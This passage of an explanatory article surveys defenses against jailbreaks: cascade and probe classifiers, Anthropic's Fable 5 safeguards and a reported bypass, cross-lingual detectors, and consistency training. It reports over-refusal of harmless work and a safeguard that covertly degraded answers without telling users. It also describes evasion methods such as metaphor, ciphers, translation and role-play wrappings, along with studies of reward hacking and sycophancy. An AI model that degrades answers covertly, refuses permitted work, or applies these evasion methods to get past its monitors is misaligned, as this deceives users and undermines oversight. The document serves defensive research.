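With invented catch rates of 97% for the small classifier and 95% for the main one, the cascade would catch $0.97 \times 0.95 = 0.9215$, or about 92%, if their mistakes were independent. It would reach 95% if the small classifier flagged everything the main one would catch, but it can never do better than the main classifier alone. If either classifier could block an exchange by itself, the two would catch 99.85%, again assuming independent mistakes, but harmless users would be blocked by the false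 positives of both.

An attacker wants to find the inputs that the small classifier handles worst. If that classifier flags only 20% of the harmful exchanges that use a particular disguise, the cascade catches at most 20% of them, however good the main classifier is.

What the first stage detects also matters. In OpenAI's system for biology, it determines only whether the content is about biology, while Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic train theirs to recognise harmful exchanges and jailbreak attempts. A conversation that uses a metaphor to avoid mentioning biology can still look like an attempt to hide something, which favours Anthropic's design. But a new kind of jailbreak that involves open discussion of biology would trigger a topic filter, and it might not resemble anything in the training data for Anthropic's first stage.

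Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of them worked on all eight questions. However, experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists, even after hundreds of thousands of queries.

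### Reading the guarded model's internal state

The final version replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*. As the guarded model processes each token $t$, the probe collects the numbers from all its layers into one long list $\psi_t$ and computes

$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The guarded model already computes $\psi_t$, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

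The probe has to judge an exchange before it is complete, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Two conversations may open with the same harmless explanation, after which only one turns harmful. If training counted every token equally, the probe would learn to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and then weighting each position's error by how harmful the probe considered it:

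$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad \text{weight}_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Positions with low scores have almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation has a large weight, so training discourages such alarms. The averaging also keeps a single odd token from triggering the guard.

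In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time, close to the rate for a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe made different mistakes. This may be because the probe can read a disguised request after the model has decoded it. But nobody had adapted these recorded attacks to fool a probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

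In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of their scores.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Cost of guarding | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
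| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. The evidence for greater robustness is less clear. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the lowest rate of the four systems, but at the earlier cascade's rate they would have found only about 1.7 in the same number of queries. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how this version performs against the kind of expert attack that defeated the earlier cascade.

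Pooling the results for the three newer systems strengthens the case for reading the question and answer together. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to those systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally robust, a split this favourable to the newer ones would happen less than 5% of the time. However, Anthropic changed the test conditions for the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers the grading criteria for sample questions and paid more for universal methods. The higher pay and extra guidance should have made those tests more demanding for the systems, but the new questions could have been easier or harder to get answered.

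The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, during which the classifiers ran without affecting users. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for the original 2025 system. Their rebuilt version of that system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the exchange classifier was added.

A refusal rate of one query in 2,000 is also an average across all topics. Suppose biology and chemistry made up 1% of the traffic and accounted for all the refusals. The refusal rate for those subjects would then be 5%, a hundred times the average.

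### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected organisations with fewer safeguards. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this *fallback* happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is far more often than Sonnet 4.5's one query in 2,000, although a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects.

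Falling back to an older model makes a false positive less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. An attacker flagged by the classifier also gets an answer, but only help that Anthropic already considers acceptable to offer through the older model. Attackers still want to avoid being flagged, since unflagged requests go to the stronger model.

Fable 5's broadest rule covered biology. At launch, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to Opus. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but Anthropic wasn't confident that a narrow rule was enough for Fable 5, because well-funded attackers might seek help with risky research and the model could now do more of the work. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than models built specially for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would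 affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes four categories of use. An *exploit*, in this context, is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
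| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

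The requests that Anthropic blocks as a safety margin fall mostly in the low-risk and benign categories. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a harmful request needs more than a slight disguise. If a disguise lowers a request's risk score by at most $d$, lowering the blocking threshold by $d$ cancels its effect.

Tests before the launch gave mixed evidence about more determined attacks. An outside bounty program produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another partner sent harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests,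 which a classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss.

### The suspension in June

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone.

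Anthropic judged the bypass to be minor. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the technique reached only the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless, and not the more dangerous abilities beyond it, so the margin worked as intended. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can repeat the comparison with other public models.

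Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report and doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a variation designed to avoid it. CERT expressed the same reservation about the patch for Cylance's antivirus product. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which inconvenienced programmers who had never tried to bypass anything.

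The episode also exposed a disagreement about how to measure severity. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Ratings depend on how much capability a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easily an attacker can obtain it and turn it into a real attack. A jailbreak that adds no capability gets the lowest rating regardless of the other factors, so Amazon's technique would probably be rated lowest if Anthropic's comparison is right. The rating also depends on when the jailbreak is assessed. Revealing a famous software vulnerability would have been serious before anyone knew about it, but the same output would add nothing today.

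### Complaints about harmless questions

Many users found that the safety margin made the model refuse to help with ordinary work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had predicted that some users would be frustrated.

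A safeguard that users couldn't detect drew a stronger reaction when it was discovered. When Fable 5 identified a request about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it weakened its answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, objected that such limits would also hinder scientists who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Within a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

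Hidden limits have one security advantage over a visible fallback, which lets an attacker see immediately that an attempt has failed, adjust the wording and try again. But an honest user who doesn't know about a false positive can't report it, rephrase the question or switch to another model. They may also trust a deliberately degraded answer.

Anthropic now also discourages repeated attempts by charging for some requests that its classifiers stop. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, says that users pay for requests stopped by the biology, distillation and AI development classifiers, even if the model hasn't written anything yet. These categories have the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Requests that the cybersecurity classifier stops before the model has written anything are free, presumably because too many of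 them are harmless. The page tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity tasks.

As with Opus 5.5, the classifiers check everything the model reads, which makes it harder to hide a request in an attachment. However, one document can trigger a fallback in a conversation about something else, and the fallback may recur while the flagged text remains.

### The narrower biology classifier

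Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, cutting fallbacks by about 85%. The classifier follows rules that describe harmless uses in detail, which are meant to let Fable 5 interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms, teach biology and support healthcare professionals. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

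The 85% figure covers all biology-related fallbacks, including those triggered by harmful requests, so it is not strictly a reduction in false positives. If the new classifier catches as many dangerous requests as the old one, the fallbacks that disappeared were all false positives, and at least 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks in the comparison had been unnecessary. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a miss rate for either version.

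Narrowing a topic rule may also make it easier to manipulate. When nearly all biology requests went to a weaker model, an attacker gained nothing by presenting a request as a student's question. Now that educational and clinical questions can go to the stronger model, a dangerous request that looks like one of these may get through. Anthropic reduced this risk by continuing to block advanced research whatever its stated purpose, so the classifier's decision depends more on how specialised the content is than on why someone wants it.

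Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, keeps this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models are the same underneath, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that everyone can use it. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) describes Mythos's safeguards as more permissive in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which fits better with verified users still being subject to rules. Organisations working in security or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through verification programs that Anthropic recently expanded. The less capable Opus 5 and 5.5 have narrower safeguards, and Anthropic expects most requests to them to go through without a fallback.

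### How wide should the margin be?

Suppose that a classifier could estimate the probability $p$ that a request is harmful. Let $H$ be the expected harm from answering a harmful request, and $B$ the loss when a harmless user doesn't get the stronger model's answer. Blocking is better when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If $H$ is 10,000 times $B$, the system should block every request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests it blocks near that threshold will be harmless, but blocking them will still be the right decision. With fallback, if Opus's answer is worth 90% as much as Fable's, the loss $B$ shrinks to a tenth of its value and the threshold falls to about 0.001%.

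This is the best argument for Anthropic's approach, especially in biology, where the worst outcome could be an irreversible catastrophe. Anthropic says that waiting for a precise classifier, rather than using the broad rule, would also have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, including for the large majority of users who never ask about biology.

Critics can accept the formula but dispute the values. Blocking a request may do much more than inconvenience one user. If it delays a treatment or leaves a vulnerability unrepaired, it harms other people, and $B$ should include that loss. Anthropic itself says that biology and medicine offer AI's greatest opportunity, and that defenders gain more than attackers from finding vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly. $H$ should count only the harm that other available tools wouldn't make possible. In the case that led to the suspension, Anthropic's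 own tests suggest that this extra harm was close to zero.

These objections are stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Finding a weakness is often the first step in repairing it, and other models can already find many of the same ones. Verified access to Mythos reduces the loss for organisations that qualify, but an independent programmer or a small laboratory may not qualify. In biology, the August change supports both sides. It suggests that the original margin blocked a great many harmless questions, but it also shows that Anthropic could correct much of this after release.

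Anthropic has published much more about how often its safeguards interrupt users than about how many harmful requests the margin stops, so outsiders can't calculate whether the margin is the right width. But they can tell that no reasonable width would stop some harmful requests written in metaphor. Such a request may get a risk score as low as an ordinary riddle's, so a margin wide enough to catch it would also block riddles.

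## Can a detector judge meaning regardless of form?

Instead of widening the safety margin, some researchers try to make the risk score depend on what a request means. Ideally, a request would get the same verdict in English, in Zulu, in a cipher or read aloud. If $T$ is any change of form that preserves the meaning, the defense should be invariant to it:

$$D(T(x)) = D(x)$$

A guard that blocks everything also satisfies this equation, so the verdict must change when a small edit changes the harm, such as replacing "bread" with "bomb" in a question about how to make something.

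Invariance to language is awkward to measure because translating a request also rewords it. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* separates the two effects by also paraphrasing the requests in English, and finds that changing the language has an effect beyond that of rewording.

### Comparing a request with known attacks

The simplest method works entirely outside the protected model. An *embedding model* turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Multilingual versions place a Russian sentence close to its English translation. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, used one to build a guard that needs no training. They collected 13,811 harmful English prompts, called the *codebook*, and computed an embedding $c$ for each. When a request $x$ arrives in any language, the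 guard computes its embedding $f(x)$ and finds the closest entry in the codebook $C$:

$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} f(x) \cdot c$$

Every embedding has length 1, so the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The guard blocks the request if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold.

Alanova and colleagues translated four English test sets into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a guard scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

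| Test set | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Caught at 1% false positives, English | Caught at 1% false positives, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack templates | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| Prompts from the codebook's own source | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| JailbreakBench (varied harms) | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 (varied unsafe content) | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

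On the two varied sets, the guard ranked prompts about as badly in English as in translation. It was weak in every language because the prompts didn't resemble anything in the codebook. The method can recognise a familiar attack in a new language, which is a narrower ability than recognising harm.

A larger codebook doesn't solve this. The score is a maximum, so adding entries can raise it but never lower it, for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. On prompts from the codebook's own source, the guard flagged 95% of harmful English prompts and 63% of harmless ones with a quarter of the codebook, and 98% and 80% with all of it.

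Those false positive rates also cast doubt on the best result. As a filter in front of three language models, the codebook cut successful jailbreaks from the same source by 96% on average, but those from Aegis by only 19%. A guard that catches a quarter of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate would not normally cut jailbreaks by 96%, so the filter may also have blocked many harmless prompts.

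### Finding the layer where translations look alike

A guard can instead read the internal state of the model it protects. *OmniGuard* describes such a guard, which is separate from the one of the same name that also covers video. Its designers assumed that a sentence and its translation produce nearly the same internal state somewhere inside a model, and that a classifier placed there would work in many languages.

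To find the right layer, they gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of English sentences and their translations. At each layer, they averaged the internal state over the tokens of each sentence. With $e_i$ for the average of the $i$-th English sentence and $l_i$ for that of its translation, they computed

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(e_i, l_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(e_i, l_j)$$

The first term measures how similar sentences are to their own translations, and the second how similar they are to translations of other sentences. Without the subtraction, a layer that made all sentences look alike would score well. If true translations have an average similarity of 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.5, then $U$ is 0.3.

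Across 53 natural languages, $U$ peaked at layer 57 of 81. For images, the designers paired each picture with a caption and found the peak at layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B, a vision-language model. For speech, they paired recordings with transcripts and found the peak at layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni 8B.

They then trained a small neural network to predict harm from the state at the chosen layer, without changing the model. For text, they translated 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, into 52 other languages and 20 ciphers and encodings. The network trained on only half of the resulting 73 forms, which include English. Accuracy depended heavily on the layer, averaging 73.4% at layer 57, 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer across four tests of toxic text.

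| Input | OmniGuard's accuracy | Best other guard |
|---|---|---|
| Six multilingual text tests | 86.4% | 83.2% |
| Text in languages and ciphers left out of training | 81.9% | 75.1% |
| Images with a typed question | 95.4% | 88.7% |
| Disguised text inside an image | 79.7% | 74.4% |
| Speech | 93.1% | none available |

For ciphers and encodings, accuracy averaged 73.1%, compared with 86.2% for natural languages.

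These figures probably overstate how well OmniGuard works. Another guard, which flagged almost nothing, scored near 0% on most of the text tests and about 50% on three of them. Most of the tests must therefore consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, and a guard can score well on them by flagging too much. On the three balanced tests, OmniGuard scored 73% to 77%, and PolyGuard, a separate guard model trained in 17 languages, scored 76% to 78%.

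The pattern of failures is more encouraging. OmniGuard tended to be more accurate in languages where the underlying model was better at a separate task, judging whether a text was positive or negative. In the notation for the general form, its miss rate $m(v)$ tends to be high where the chance of a usable answer $u(v)$ is low, so the forms it misses are often ones the attacker can't use. Its clearest failure may be an example. OmniGuard caught only 0.4% of requests written in Base64 inside an image, which Molmo-7B may not have been able to read, compared with at least 98.8% under four kinds of image disguise.

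Like Anthropic's probe, the guard takes little compute. It took 0.04 seconds in a test where the fastest other guard took 4.85 seconds. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it.

### Is harm in the shared part?

A layer can represent the general meaning of translated sentences similarly without representing their harmfulness similarly. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for harm directly in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the refusal direction $r_{\text{en}}$ from English prompts and the corresponding difference $r_L$ between harmful and harmless prompts in language $L$. They then measured how much of the English direction survives:

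$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

A value of 100% would mean that harm in language $L$ moves the internal state as far along the English direction as harm in English does. At layer 16 of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the value was about 27% for Swahili in Llama and ranged from −8% to 9% for the other eleven combinations of model and language.

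Native speakers had also rewritten the translated prompts to sound natural in their own culture. The rewritten versions pointed in almost the same direction as the literal ones, with cosines above 0.95, so most of the loss came from the language itself. Physical and culturally specific concepts may be even harder to match across languages. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which these concepts aligned less reliably than abstract ones.

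The result suggests that a classifier trained on English alone would be poor at detecting harmful prompts in Hausa, even if the model understands Hausa. It doesn't refute OmniGuard, whose classifier was trained on many languages and could learn a different signal for harm in each. Oppong and colleagues also studied much smaller models and did not choose the layer by $U$.

### Probes that learn the shape of a request

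A classifier that reads internal states can also learn to detect something other than harmfulness, even when all the prompts are in English. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in seven open models. Accuracy was at least 98% on new prompts from the same datasets. On two other collections of harmful prompts, the same probes caught between 0% and 43%.

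The researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also reworded the requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had largely learned to recognise the typical phrasing of the harmful examples. They also had a false positive rate of 40% to 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

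These probes mainly read the last layer, which was the worst choice in OmniGuard's comparison, and each was trained on a narrow pair of datasets. Training on more varied examples, as Anthropic did for its deployed probes, should make such shortcuts less useful. OmniGuard's published tests can't rule out that it relies on them, though, because most include few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones.

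### Training a detector on translations

Designers can train a detector to treat translations of the same prompt alike. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* with MLJailDe, a small guard that reads only the prompt. They had a language model translate each of 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, into ten languages, including Tamil, Burmese and Swahili.

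Bad translations would mistrain the detector, so Jiang and colleagues filtered them out by *back-translation*. The language model made three translations of every prompt and translated each one back into English, and the researchers discarded any version whose meaning had changed. They then checked that a translated jailbreak still produced harmful answers and that a translated harmless prompt still produced an equivalent answer. They kept at most one version of each prompt per language, which left 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks in 11 languages.

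The detector represents each prompt $i$ as a vector $z_i$ of length 1. Besides an ordinary classification loss, training minimises

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/0.1}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_j/0.1}}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the set of other prompts in the training batch with the same label as $i$. The loss is small when a jailbreak's vector is close to those of other jailbreaks, whatever their language, and far from those of harmless prompts.

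MLJailDe reached an F1 score of 98.5%, while GPT-5 reached 95.5% when asked to label the same prompts. MLJailDe averaged 97.3% over five training runs. When Jiang and colleagues left one language out of training and tested on it, the F1 score averaged 97.1%, with a low of 87.7% for Burmese. The score stayed above 95% when they left out six languages at once.

When trained on English alone, the detector caught only 10.6% of the jailbreaks, or about 35 of 330, and 30 of the 330 were in English. It could hardly handle a second language, whereas the version trained on ten languages could handle an eleventh. Training on unfiltered translations raised the F1 score to 96.7%, so most of the improvement came from seeing other languages at all.

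The test contained only 60 different prompts, each in 11 versions, from the same collection as the training data. The detector's success in unseen languages is surprising because its base model, DeBERTa-v3, learned mainly from English text. The detector may have relied partly on features of jailbreak prompts that survive translation, such as their length and layout. If so, it could miss a short harmful question in Tamil.

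Other trained guards do much worse when the prompts come from a different source. *SingGuard* (2026) compares guards on a set of parallel translations and on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts collected in many languages. The F1 score of one version of Qwen3Guard fell from 0.84 on the translations to 0.52 on RTP-LX, and WildGuard's fell from 0.77 to 0.55. SingGuard's largest model scored 0.89 on RTP-LX, so high scores are possible on the harder set.

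### Training the model to ignore the wrapping

*Consistency training* changes the protected model itself, teaching it to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the original. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to jailbreaks and to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

Take a *clean* prompt that asks what 2 + 2 is and offers the options (A) 4 and (B) 5. The *wrapped* prompt is the same question with a sentence in front, which says that a maths expert usually answers (B). In the output-based version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the clean prompt. If its answer $y$ is (A), training then makes that answer more likely after the wrapped prompt, by minimising

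$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$$

The activation-based version, activation consistency training (ACT), uses no answers. It compares the internal states $h$ at every layer, over the tokens that both prompts share at the end, which here means the question and its options:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \text{average of } \lVert h(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_0(x_{\text{clean}}) \rVert^2$$

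The states $h_0$ come from the model before training. ACT therefore trains the model to process the question as if the sentence about the expert weren't there.

For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plain harmful request. The wrapped prompt hides that request in a role play or a long list of harmless requests, or adds text around it. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

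| Measure | Original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Attack success rate, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |
| Sycophantic answers avoided | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests, which were designed to resemble harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data, with helpful answers, would reduce these refusals, but they did not try it. Some of the attacks were of kinds used in training.

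A model can also memorise the wrappings it has seen. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this happens because BCT trains on a fixed set of answers. In their version, the model in training writes its own answer to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, which gets the clean prompt, scores every token $y_t$:

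$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{wrapped}}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{clean}})$$

If the model starts to help with a disguised request, the frozen copy gives the model's words a low probability, because the copy would have refused the plain request. That makes $\delta_t$ large, and training pushes the model away from such answers.

Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. Attacks succeeded on 97% of new harmful requests without a defense and on about 1% or fewer with the new method. The paper's results for BCT are inconsistent, with a defense rate of 87% in the abstract but an average attack success rate of 5% in the detailed results. The two methods differ more clearly in their side effects. BCT reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit scores on three general tests, while the new method preserved much more of the model's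 ability.

Consistency can carry over to wrappings that were not used in training. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that list biographical facts about a person until the model adopts that person's identity. After BCT on facts about one historical dictator, the model no longer adopted any of the 43 other identities they tested. The activation-based methods transferred less well. When users repeatedly rejected a model's answers, models trained with these methods gave replies that resembled distress more often than before training.

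### Copying a wrong answer

Consistency training assumes that the answer to the clean prompt is right. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that answer is wrong. They trained various kinds of misbehaviour into open models, then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT.

One kind was *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. BCT cut the rate of reward hacking by 48.5 percentage points on average, and ACT cut it by 55.2 points. But sycophancy rose by 10.0 points with BCT and 18.8 points with ACT. The increase was consistent across ACT runs, with sycophancy falling in only 2 of 20, but less certain for BCT, where it fell in 7 of 20.

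Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered clean prompts correctly. The sycophantic models in this experiment often gave flawed answers even to clean prompts, and training spread the flaw. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes habits that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens stable ones. Reward hacking took many forms in their models, but sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of praise and agreement.

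The same applies to any invariant guard. A perfectly invariant guard that misclassifies a dangerous request as harmless in English will make the same mistake in every language and encoding. If it wrongly blocks a medical question in English, it will also block that question in Yoruba. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults before consistency training and looking for new ones afterwards.

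### Forms that nobody trained on

A detector can recognize the same meaning in different forms only if its training data covers those forms or the model already represents them similarly. OmniGuard's classifier, trained on English, performed close to chance when harmful requests were written as lists or strings in a computer program. With fewer than five examples it became almost perfect, so the defender could adapt quickly, but only after finding the new form.

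A cipher that the sender explains in the prompt may be harder to detect. A capable model can decode the message step by step as it writes its answer. A classifier that reads only the prompt runs before the internal state contains the decoded request, and no choice of layer would fix that. The classifier would have to keep reading as the model writes, as Anthropic's probe does.

### When form is part of the meaning

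Some changes of form also change the right answer. Han and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a film scene in which a scammer tries to get a victim's bank details. The model trained with BCT wrote the scene, and the model trained with their method refused. They count the refusal as a success because the plain request was for a script to use in a real scam. But a screenwriter could reasonably want such a scene for a film about fraud. Training a model to ignore the fictional setting assumes that the setting never changes the right answer.

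Pictures raise a similar difficulty. A layer chosen because images resemble their captions there may represent only faintly the small details that captions omit.

A disguise can be evidence of a harmful purpose, since few people would put an innocent chemistry question in a cipher. A detector that scores a request the same in every form ignores this evidence. An operator could use it by letting a disguise raise the risk score but never lower it, though this would produce more false positives.

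## Can a defense be built so that disguise never helps?

If a disguise can raise a guard's risk score but never lower it, the guard's designers don't have to predict which disguise an attacker will choose. Malware researchers have built detectors with this property and proved that certain kinds of tampering can't fool them. The reasoning behind these detectors starts from how hard it is to change an attribute.

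### The cost of changing an attribute

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a program that predicts success could use the number of books. But parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books.

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule $f$ that gives each set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has features $x$ and can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, for a payoff of

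$$f(y) - c(x,y)$$

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury has to choose the rule first and aims for verdicts that are correct for the original features.

Suppose each book costs 0.1 and the school wants to admit children from homes with more than 50 books. If it publishes a minimum of 51, a family with 32 books can buy 19 more for 1.9 and get in. A minimum of 70 works better, because a family with 51 books will buy the 19 it needs, while a family with 50 would have to spend 2, which is all that admission is worth to it. If books were free, every family could reach any minimum, and the school could learn nothing from the number of books.

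Hardt and colleagues proved that when each state has its own cost, as here, Jury can do as well as possible by requiring a minimum amount of the costly quantity, and can find a nearly optimal minimum from examples. For general costs, getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Disguise can also make an attack less useful to the attacker. A spammer can get past a filter by removing the link to malware, but the message then no longer serves its purpose. Similarly, a disguise is less useful if it makes a language model answer badly. Translating a request into a language the model knows well has almost no drawback for the attacker, so language resembles the free books.

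Such rules also make things harder for honest people. In the example, families with 51 to 69 books qualify but still have to buy more. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes an earlier measure of this, the *social burden*, which is the least effort a qualified person must make to be accepted.

### Two ways to guarantee robustness

In Hardt and colleagues' game, an attacker who values success highly enough will accept any finite cost. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, look for guarantees that hold however many changes the attacker makes, as long as the designers have considered each kind of change.

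Write $P \preceq P'$ if the attacker can turn program $P$ into program $P'$ using those changes. Let $\phi(P)$ be the program's features, $f$ a classifier that turns them into a risk score, and $\tau$ the threshold for flagging a program. The detector is robust if, whenever $P \preceq P'$,

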